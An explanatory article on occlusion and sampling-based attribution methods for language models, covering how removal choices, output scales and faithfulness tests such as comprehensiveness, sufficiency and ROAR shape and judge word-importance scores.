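# Occlusion and sampling-based explanations of language models: how faithful they are and what they cost

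## Explaining a prediction by removing words

Occlusion and sampling-based explanations are methods for finding which parts of a text led a language model to a particular output. An analyst removes or replaces a word or phrase in the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. If removing "hate" from a film review shifts the model's prediction from negative towards neutral, the word mattered to that prediction. These are called removal-based methods, and they differ mostly in how they make this comparison.

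Such experiments are needed because nobody writes down the rules a neural network follows. The network learns its behaviour from data and stores it as millions or billions of numerical parameters, so people who want to debug a model, or who have to justify a decision it contributed to, cannot look up those rules. There is also some legal pressure. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) quotes a recital of the European Union's data protection regulation under which people subject to purely automated decisions should be able to obtain an explanation.

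### What the model computes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the token inside the network. The sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" has nine tokens if each word is one token.

Much of the research in this area deals with classifiers, models that choose among a fixed set of labels such as "positive" and "negative". A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A model that writes text computes probabilities in much the same way, with every token in its vocabulary as a possible label, so the same methods can explain why it produced a given next word.

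A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. A backward pass runs from output to input and calculates, in one run, how sensitive the output is to each number in the input. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to adjust the parameters.

A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. BERT, the best-known example, learned by predicting 15% of the words in its training text. Researchers often adapt these models into the classifiers that need explaining. The models can also supply likely replacements for a removed word.

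### Attribution scores, and two ways to judge them

An attribution score is a number assigned to a word, phrase or passage for its contribution to one output of the model. A positive score means the text raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered the output. A heat map shows the scores as colours over the text. The scores apply to parts of one input, whereas "sample-based explanation" can also mean tracing an output to training examples, as in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023).

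A heat map that looks sensible may still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge weighs factors that did not drive the prediction, and a more convincing explanation can do more harm.

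This distinction makes explanations hard to check. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because good-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection to how the model works. Improved user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Human ratings do not help either, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model. Nor does comparing the explanation with words that annotators marked as important, because a faithful explanation of a mistake ought to look odd.

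*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) measured both faithfulness and agreement with human annotators on three datasets and three types of network. Models whose explanations scored high on faithfulness did not necessarily score high on agreement, which is some evidence that the two qualities don't always go together in practice. The study's faithfulness measure was itself a removal test, which masked the top-scored words and measured how much the model's performance fell. This is the usual approach, but it has problems of its own.

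Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, because an explanation loses information by simplifying, and someone will always find an input where it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. This seems clearly right for attribution scores, since one number per word cannot show that "not" matters only because "good" comes after it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved this limitation for five common methods, including occlusion, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The scores in every group of words add up to the change in output from removing that group only if the model behaves linearly, meaning that each word adds a fixed amount whatever surrounds it.

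### Three choices behind every method

There are many ways to remove a word and see what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reviewed 26 existing methods in *Explaining by Removing* and found that three choices specify each one: how the method removes a feature, which model output it measures, and how it summarises the changes. They call any unit of input a feature. In text, it can be a token, a word or a longer phrase.

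Most networks need a complete input, so removing a feature means choosing what to put in its place. Covert and colleagues write $F(x_S)$ for the output when the model has only the features in a set $S$. The simplest method sets all other features to zero or some default value. Another draws replacements from a generative model. A third, marginalisation, averages the output over many possible replacements, each weighted by its probability. A fourth trains a model to handle missing features.

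"Without the word" means something different under each of these options. In "I ___ the movie", replacements drawn from the dataset at large, regardless of the rest of the sentence, may include "Tuesday". Drawing from the distribution of words given the rest of the sentence will produce "saw" or "loved", and sometimes the original word, "hate". Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over this conditional distribution is the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability, though they concede that it is hard to compute. Some techniques in their survey don't fully remove the information; blurring part of a photograph, for instance, can leave a mountain recognisable.

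The analyst can measure how removing a word changes a probability, a logit, or the model's loss, which is its error measured against the correct label. This choice can change the scores a lot. Suppose that removing a word lowers the "negative" logit by 2 while the "positive" logit stays at 0. If the "negative" logit started at 2, the probability of "negative" drops from 0.88 to 0.50. If it started at 6, the probability drops only from 0.998 to 0.982, so the word looks almost irrelevant even though its effect on the logit is the same. The change in loss shows whether the word made the model more correct. A word that drove the model to a wrong answer therefore gets a negative score when the analyst uses the loss, but a high score when the analyst uses the probability or logit of that answer.

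**Summary.** Nine words have 512 possible subsets, and nobody wants to read 512 outputs. In a shorter version of the same work, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), the three researchers write out the formulas that condense them. With $u(S)$ for the watched output when only the set $S$ remains, and $D$ for the full set of words, occlusion gives word $i$ the score

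$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

The reverse approach adds one word to an empty input and measures the change, $u(\{i\}) - u(\{\})$. More complex methods use many subsets of the words. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding a word over every order in which the input's words could be added. A surrogate model is a simple model, often linear, fitted to match the large model's outputs on altered versions of the input.

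These methods can give very different scores to the same words. Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and either word is enough to move the output from 0 to 1. Removing either word alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion scores both words at 0. Adding either word to a review that has neither raises the output to 1, so scoring by addition gives both words a 1. The Shapley value gives each word 0.5. All three scores correctly describe the model's behaviour, but a reader who doesn't know which method was used could easily draw the wrong conclusion from any of them.

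The framework also shows how close many methods are. Three of the methods in the survey each differ from occlusion in a single choice:

| Method | Removal | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | Prediction | Remove one unit at a time |
| PredDiff | Average over replacements that fit the surroundings | Prediction | Remove one unit at a time |
| CXPlain | Set to zero | Loss against the true label | Remove one unit at a time |
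| RISE | Set to zero | Prediction | Average output over random subsets that keep the unit |

The three choices can be combined in any way, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new combinations. When two methods disagree about a sentence, any of the three choices may be the cause, and a comparison that changes two of them at once cannot show which one caused the disagreement.

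### The gradient-based alternative

Gradient-based methods take nothing out. They score words from the derivative of the output with respect to their embeddings, which a backward pass supplies. The oldest version here is saliency. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it on images, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied it to text. With $S_c$ for the model's score for label $c$ and $e_i$ for the embedding of word $i$, saliency is

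$$\left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_i} \right|,$$

or how sharply the score would react to a tiny nudge of the embedding. This produces one value for every dimension of the embedding, so a further step has to merge several hundred values into one score per word. Atanasova and colleagues tried both a plain average and the Euclidean norm (the length of the list of values taken as a vector). The plain average did much worse for some methods, probably because it smooths out the differences.

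Input times gradient multiplies the derivative by the embedding, $e_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial e_i$, and keeps the sign. Ancona and colleagues explain the multiplication with an investment example. Let future capital be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar is better put in the second. But the first investment contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second only $10,000. These contributions, each a derivative times the amount invested, explain the total.

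Both formulas look at the slope in one spot, and the slope there can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, so the input gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

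$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $x_i$ is one number in the input. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the input gets its full credit of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The 2017 paper also presented the method as the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offers four sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely.

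Occlusion is closely related to two gradient methods, integrated gradients and input times gradient. Ancona and colleagues show that when occlusion replaces a feature with zero, the resulting score equals the feature's value times the average slope of the model's output as that feature alone increases or decreases from zero to its actual value. Integrated gradients with the same zero baseline averages the slope as all the features change together, while input times gradient uses only the slope at the actual input. The three methods agree exactly on a linear model.

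### Direct evidence and its price

Language models are far from linear, which causes problems for saliency. Li and colleagues found an early example when they gave "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" to a simple recurrent network. The network correctly rated the sentence very negative, but saliency put all the emphasis on "the plot is interesting" and gave no credit to "I hate the movie". When they gave the network only the second clause, it confidently answered "positive", so it must have relied on the first. Removing words exposed the failure here, but one sentence and a network that is tiny by later standards are little evidence of how often saliency fails. A year later, two of the same researchers wrote in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) that saliency rests on an "overly strong assumption" of linearity.

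The main attraction of removal-based methods is that the score is a difference between two outputs that the model really produced. The first drawback is that every removal requires a forward pass. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that a gradient takes one or a few forward and backward passes, while removal takes at least one altered run per feature. The extra runs matter a great deal for a long document but hardly at all for a nine-word sentence, where integrated gradients may well be slower than removal, since Sundararajan and colleagues run it with 20 to 300 steps.

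The other drawback is that the extra runs use sentences with missing words, which are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out (about images) that a score may drop because the network was not trained on such inputs. Harbecke raises the further risk that, in text, the model uses the broken grammar itself as a clue. This would most obviously affect a classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatical.

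Gradient-based methods have the same problem. Only a finite set of points in the embedding space corresponds to actual tokens, and a tiny change to a token's embedding produces a point that matches none of them. The all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text is not a valid input either, as they acknowledge. Harbecke concludes that gradient-based explanations lack a theoretical justification for language, while granting that a model's behaviour near an input sometimes indicates its behaviour further away. This conclusion is probably too harsh for methods whose scores can be tested in other ways. Removal still has an advantage, because an analyst can choose replacements that leave a normal sentence, while a derivative always describes changes that no text could produce. However, removal requires more forward passes.

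## Occlusion: removing one word or phrase at a time

Occlusion is the simplest removal-based method. To score a word, an analyst runs the model on the full sentence and records the output for one label. The analyst then removes the word, runs the model on what remains and subtracts the second output from the first. The analyst restores each word before removing the next, so scoring every word in a nine-word sentence takes ten forward passes.

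The procedure works for phrases too. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, write the score of a word or phrase $p$ in an input $x$ as

$$\phi(p, x) = s(x) - s(x_{-p};\, 0_p).$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for the label before the softmax, $x_{-p}$ is the rest of the input, and $0_p$ stands for padding tokens, the filler that brings short inputs up to a common length. A phrase's score is usually not the sum of its words' scores, so each phrase needs its own forward pass.

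### From tables and photographs to text

Occlusion is older than its use on text. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed explaining a prediction by comparing it with the one the classifier would make if the value of one feature were unknown. For a classifier that predicts whether a Titanic passenger survived, that feature might be the passenger's sex. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which describes this work, notes that few classifiers accept an unknown value. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore averaged the prediction over the values the feature could take, so one of the earliest versions of occlusion already used marginalisation.

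Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, gave the method its familiar form. To find out whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or guessed from the background, they slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus also recorded how much the square reduced the activity of a group of units inside the network, and used those drops to check another visualisation technique.

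Li, Monroe and Jurafsky applied the method to text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They measured the relative change in the model's loss, $L(e) = -\log P(\text{correct label})$, and averaged it over the set $E$ of test examples containing the word $w$:

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{L(e, \neg w) - L(e)}{L(e)}$$

The paper prints the terms of the numerator in the opposite order, but its reported scores fit this version. A score of 1 means erasing the word doubled the loss, and a score of −0.9 means erasing it cut the loss by 90%.

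The researchers trained three recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, to rate film reviews on a five-level scale. "Masterpiece" scored 3.3 in a simple network, 32 in an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains) and 104 in an LSTM that reads in both directions. The gates may help a network focus on sentiment words, as the researchers suggest, but some of the gap could come from dividing by the original loss. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.50, the score is 5.6, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.50 gives a score of 68. A more confident network can therefore get far higher scores for similar drops, and the two-directional LSTM was the most accurate of the three.

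The negative scores are probably the most useful result, because they mark the words that pushed the network toward the wrong label. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and "skip" scored −0.83 in the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". The network responded to the usual sentiment of these words and didn't account for how the rest of the sentence changed it. This error analysis only works when the analyst knows the correct label.

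### What to put in the gap

The formula doesn't specify what "removed" means. Deleting the word and closing the gap shifts the position of every later word. This matters for transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, because they record each token's position and pass information between tokens through weights called attention. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) gives an example in which deleting a token changed the attention among the remaining tokens more than replacing it did. The paper recommends replacing the word with the unknown-word token, a stand-in for words outside the model's vocabulary, because this keeps the other words in place.

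Another option is to set the word's embedding to zero. According to *Double Trouble* (2021), both the erasure study and Jin and colleagues do this, although padding tokens are only equivalent to zeros if the model's padding embedding is itself all zeros. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) uses a gradual version that multiplies the embedding by a number between 0 and 1. Smaller numbers shorten the vector without changing its direction, and 0 removes the word entirely. Kim, Yi and colleagues argue in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) that a fixed replacement such as zero creates an out-of-distribution input and makes the scores misleading.

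The mask token appears constantly in the training data of masked language models, which makes it a plausible compromise, but these models also learned to predict the missing word. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* warns that this makes scores too low, because the model can partly restore the word from its context. The token may also become less familiar to BERT when it is trained further as a classifier, since that training normally uses complete sentences.

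The choice of replacement can change the scores considerably. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, explained a prediction by RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, for the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". The highest score of any token was 1, the largest possible change in probability, with deletion, but 0.35 with the unknown-word token. One example can't show which replacement is more faithful, but it is a good reason to try at least two before relying on a score.

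### The scale of the output

Scores also depend on whether the analyst subtracts probabilities, log-probabilities or log-odds. The odds of a label with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In these three invented cases, removing a word lowers the probability by the same amount:

| Probability before and after removal | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
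|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.55 to 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 to 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |

Log-probabilities magnify changes in probabilities near 0, while log-odds magnify changes in those near either 0 or 1. For a classifier with two labels, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used log-odds, which they called "weight of evidence". Because log-odds are infinite when a probability $p$ is exactly 0 or 1, the researchers first replaced $p$ with $(pN+1)/(N+K)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ is the number of labels. With 1,000 examples and two labels, a probability of 1 becomes about 0.999.

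Log-odds seem better for comparing words when the model is nearly certain. Probabilities make it easier to see how close the decision came to changing.

### "Not interesting": a worked example

Suppose that a sentiment model gives these scores, with positive numbers for positive sentiment:

| Words in the input | Score |
|---|---|
| (none) | 0 |
| "interesting" | +2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not interesting" | −2 |

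Occlusion scores "interesting" by subtracting the score for "not" from the score for the full phrase, which gives −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5. It scores "not" by subtracting the score for "interesting" instead, which gives −2 − 2 = −4.

The −4 makes sense, since "not" turned a positive phrase into a negative one. The −1.5 looks wrong because "interesting" is a positive word, which the model scores at +2 on its own, yet a heat map would show it in the colour for negative words. Jin and colleagues illustrate this problem with the same phrase. The sentence becomes less negative without "interesting", so occlusion gives the word a negative score.

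The arithmetic is correct, though. With "not" in place, adding "interesting" moves the output from −0.5 to −2, because it gives "not" something to negate. Occlusion measures a word's effect in this sentence, with every other word in place. It does not measure whether the model treats "interesting" as a positive word in general, which is probably what a reader of a heat map wants to know. Jin and colleagues' method is designed to measure that by averaging over other surrounding words.

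The two scores add up to −5.5, although the whole phrase only moved the output from 0 to −2. Each score includes the full effect of the negation, so the sum counts it twice. Occlusion scores are therefore not shares of the output. Shapley values average over both orders of adding the words. They are 0.25 for "interesting" and −2.25 for "not", which add up to −2.

The same thing happens whenever the effect of one word depends on another. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review from the erasure study, "bonehead" scored −0.82. The word is almost always an insult, but "smartest" turns it into praise here. The score correctly shows that "bonehead" pulled the network away from the right answer, but it does not show that the problem was how the two words combine.

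### Redundant evidence

Occlusion can also miss the evidence altogether, as it did in the review that contained both "awful" and "terrible". In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) illustrate the same failure with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Covering either number leaves the value at 1, so neither number seems to matter. They were criticising earlier methods, including one of Kononenko's own.

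With more realistic numbers, the scores are small but not zero. Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.99 with both "awful" and "terrible", 0.97 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither. Occlusion gives each word a score of 0.02, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.89. Using log-odds helps only a little, because each word scores 1.1 while removing both changes the log-odds by 6.8.

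Removing one word at a time probably works worst on long documents, since a reviewer who dislikes a hotel tends to give several reasons, and removing one word leaves the other reasons in place. Harbecke and Alt expect models that read longer inputs to react little to the loss of a single word. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* makes a similar point about images, where one unknown pixel should hardly change a prediction.

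An analyst can remove several words together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A review of 120 words has 7,140 pairs, and larger groups soon become too numerous to enumerate. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky searched hotel reviews of about that length for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the predicted rating for rooms, service, value or location. They trained a second model by trial and error to choose the words, rewarding it for changing the rating and reducing the reward as it removed more words. The search found sentiment phrases about the aspect being rated, though with one of the two networks they tested, it sometimes also removed passages about other aspects of the hotel. This kind of search can find evidence that single removals miss, but its result is approximate.

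Redundancy can also make a high occlusion score misleading. In another experiment, the three researchers erased single dimensions of word embeddings instead of whole words. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, dimension 31 mattered far more than the others on almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, dimension 26 became dominant. They then removed both and retrained again, and performance did not drop, because the information was also available elsewhere. A high occlusion score therefore shows what a particular trained network relies on, but it is weak evidence that the task requires it.

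### Ungrammatical leftovers

Deleting "not" from "the film is not interesting" leaves a normal sentence, but deleting "interesting" leaves "the film is not". The model's score for that fragment may depend more on the broken grammar than on the missing word.

Harbecke and Alt show how much the ungrammatical text left by removing a word could distort an explanation. They imagine a sentiment model that rates ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but rates "It's a ." as negative, and does the same if the unknown-word token fills the gap. "Masterpiece" gets a high score, which seems right, but the score reflects grammar rather than sentiment, and almost any word whose removal breaks the sentence would get one. In a negative review, the output is already negative, so breaking the grammar doesn't change it, and even the harshest words may score close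 to zero.

This model is hypothetical, so the example shows only that the problem is possible. The problem is hard to detect from the scores alone, because a heat map of a positive review would still highlight the right words along with some odd ones. One check is to remove words that carry no sentiment, such as "a" or "the". If they get high scores, the model's output is probably changing because the removal damaged the sentence. Harbecke and Alt's solution is to fill the gap with words to which a language model assigns high probability.

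### Confident predictions from senseless inputs

Occlusion assumes that a model becomes less confident when it loses information it needs. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found that this assumption often fails. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input until any further removal would change the prediction. To save time, they estimated each word's importance from the gradient, and they report that this selected the same words as removing each one in turn.

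They ran the procedure, called input reduction, on three tasks. In reading comprehension, they shortened the question and left the paragraph unchanged. In textual entailment, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, they shortened only the second sentence. In visual question answering, they shortened the question about a picture. To find the shortest inputs, they explored several removals at each step instead of always removing the lowest-scored word. On average, 2.27 words remained in reading comprehension, 1.50 in textual entailment and 2.30 in visual question answering.

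In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", yet the model still answered correctly and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People did much worse with reduced inputs. Their score on the reading questions fell from about 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41%. When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced input beside one with randomly deleted words, people preferred each almost equally often.

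In another example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph gave practice sites for two teams. "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model's confidence barely changed, although without that word nobody could tell which team the question was about. Occlusion would therefore give "Broncos" a score near zero. Feng and colleagues argue that the model is at fault here, because the low score correctly shows that it did not need the team's name. This seems right, and the score is a good example of a faithful explanation that looks implausible.

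They also found, more troublingly for the method, that the occlusion heat map could change drastically when they recomputed it after each removal. In a question about a company that won free advertising, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step. After they removed the least important remaining word, "advertisement" became the least important, though the prediction stayed the same throughout. An occlusion score can thus depend heavily on words that score low, so it is risky to read a heat map as a stable ranking.

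This evidence has limits. Input reduction searches for fragments that preserve the prediction, so finding them gives little evidence of how models respond to a typical deletion. Occlusion removes only one word at a time, which leaves an input much closer to normal text than "did". In the three main tasks, the model also still had a full paragraph, sentence or picture to work from, although Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the reduced text was the whole input.

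Their explanation is that ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about nonsense. To test this, they trained the models further, rewarding them for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers when the input was one of the reduced examples. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with confidence down to 0.52. The average reduced question in reading comprehension grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, but the average reduced input for entailment grew only from 1.50 to 2.20 words. Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same length did not help, so the models seem to need training on the particular fragments that make them overconfident.

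## How the faithfulness of an explanation is measured

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a large network, so researchers can't check an explanation against them. Instead, they usually test whether removing high-scored words changes the output more than removing other words, as it should if the scores are faithful. Most faithfulness tests therefore remove parts of the input, as occlusion does, and share some of its problems.

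### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two tests that many later studies use. Each takes a set of words $r$ that an explanation presents as the evidence for a prediction. With $m(x)_j$ for the probability of the predicted label $j$ given the input $x$, the definitions are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

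Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the evidence is removed from the input, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the evidence is kept, so lower is better.

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for a film review. The probability is 0.40 without the two highest-scored words and 0.90 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The two words alone give almost the same probability as the full review, and removing them lowers it by more than half.

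An explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other when the text contains redundant evidence. In the earlier example of a review with "awful" and "terrible", the probability was 0.99 with both words and 0.97 with only one of them. If the other words hardly matter, an explanation that picks only "awful" gets 0.02 on both tests, which is an excellent score for sufficiency but a very poor one for comprehensiveness.

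Attribution methods score every word, so researchers must decide how many words count as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues sometimes take as many top-scored words as human annotators marked on average in each dataset. They also remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the changes in the model's output, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

These scores mean little without a baseline. On a dataset of sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, DeYoung and colleagues found that random word scores had a sufficiency of 0.487 (lower is better). Attention weights did worse, at 0.583, and the best method, LIME (which fits a surrogate model), got 0.389. On film reviews, random scores got 0.330, so 0.389 would be worse than random there.

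### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests the order of the words as well. The tester removes words one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and plots the probability of the predicted label after each step. If $p_k$ is the probability after $k$ removals, the area under the curve for $n$ removals is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}.$$

A smaller area is better, because it means the probability fell early. Suppose two explanations choose the same four words in different orders. Removing them in one order takes the probability from 0.95 to 0.60, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, which gives an area of 0.49. The other order takes the probability to 0.93, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.30, which gives an area of 0.74. Comprehensiveness for all four words is 0.65 either way, so only the curve shows which explanation ranked the important words first.

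An insertion curve plots the predicted label's probability as words are added to an empty input, starting with the highest-scored, so a larger area under the curve is better. Details vary between studies. *Double Trouble* stops deleting after 20% of the tokens. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, plot how often the predicted label changes instead of its probability. This makes a larger deletion area and a smaller insertion area better, so comparing numbers between papers requires checking what each one plots.

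### Tests that repeat the method

Removal tests are partly circular. For a single word, comprehensiveness and the occlusion score are the same subtraction, so no other method can beat occlusion on this test. That isn't guaranteed when several words are removed, because words interact, but a method that deletes words still has an advantage.

Words can be removed in different ways, such as deleting them or replacing them with BERT's suggestions, and a test gives an advantage to methods that remove words the same way it does. *Double Trouble* finds that switching between a deletion test and a BERT replacement test reversed the ranking of the methods, and argues that insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias. A good result may therefore show only that the method and the test remove words in the same way. A fairer comparison would at least use a replacement that none of the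 competing methods uses.

The other problem, which occlusion shares, is that out-of-distribution inputs can lower the probability by themselves. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers on photographs damaged in the same way, which reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information. The effect is probably smaller for text when a test deletes only a word or two.

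Sufficiency is probably the most exposed to this problem, because measuring it removes between 50% and 99% of the text. It can also make bad evidence look good. In Feng and colleagues' Tesla example, reducing the question to the single word "did" raised the model's confidence by 0.13. As evidence, "did" would therefore get a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than zero, the score for evidence that leaves the model's confidence unchanged.

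### Removing words and retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with the unfamiliar inputs that removing features creates. The tester scores the features of every training and test example and replaces the top-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with an uninformative value. The tester then trains a new network on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. If the scores are good, accuracy falls further than after random removal. The new network has learned from inputs with the same kind of gaps, so the gaps themselves should have little effect on its accuracy. A related remedy is to train the original model on masked text before explaining it.

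Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, to show the difference retraining makes. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so a bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

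ROAR requires a lot of computation. The image experiments needed 540 altered datasets, and the researchers trained five networks for each combination of method and removal level to average out chance differences. ROAR also changes what the test measures, because it judges scores computed for the original network by the accuracy of a newly trained one. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that deletion tests measure one particular model, whereas ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

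Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network too. This is reasonable, but the result is hard to interpret if accuracy doesn't fall, because the removed features may have been useless or the new network may have learned to use other evidence that the original ignored.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a ranking with no information about the model can do better under ROAR than scores that describe the model correctly. In their example, an input has two features, and the label always equals the first. The correct scores identify the feature the model relies on, which is sometimes the second. A fixed ranking that always puts the first feature on top does better, because ROAR then always removes the feature that determines the label.

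Song and colleagues found something similar with real images. They blurred the heat maps from several methods, which cannot add information about the model, and the blurred versions did better in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring makes a method remove solid patches instead of scattered pixels, and removing patches destroys more of an object. In text, a method that gives neighbouring words similar scores, and so removes whole phrases, might have the same advantage, but they tested only images.

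### Recursive ROAR

ROAR is unreliable when a text contains redundant evidence, which is common. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the model relies on "great", a faithful explanation gives "liked" a low score. ROAR masks "great", but the retrained model can use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful explanation appears to fail.

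Their recursive version recomputes the scores after every round. The tester masks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, retrains the model, scores the remaining tokens with it, masks another 10% and continues. Once "great" is masked, the retrained model has to rely on "liked". A faithful method then gives "liked" a high score, and the next round masks it. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, with a linear model's weights as the scores, the recursive test gave the same result as the ideal removal order, while ordinary ROAR did not.

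Madsen and colleagues summarise the result in one number. If $p(r)$ is the model's performance after masking a share $r$ of the tokens by score, and $b(r)$ is its performance after masking the same share at random, the measure is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \left(b(r) - p(r)\right) dr}{\int_0^1 \left(b(r) - b(1)\right) dr}.$$

Both areas are estimated from the 10% steps. A value of zero means the scores were no better than random, and 100% would mean performance dropped to its lowest level immediately.

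Madsen and colleagues tested attention weights and three gradient-based methods on eight datasets, using a recurrent network and RoBERTa, and no method was consistently best. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored 35.1% on film reviews and plain gradients 25.4%. On an artificial question-answering task that requires combining three sentences, integrated gradients scored −27.9% and plain gradients 34.0%, though with wide margins of error. On long hospital records, plain gradients looked faithful only under the recursive test. They did not test any removal-based method, and they considered Shapley values too computationally demanding to calculate for every example.

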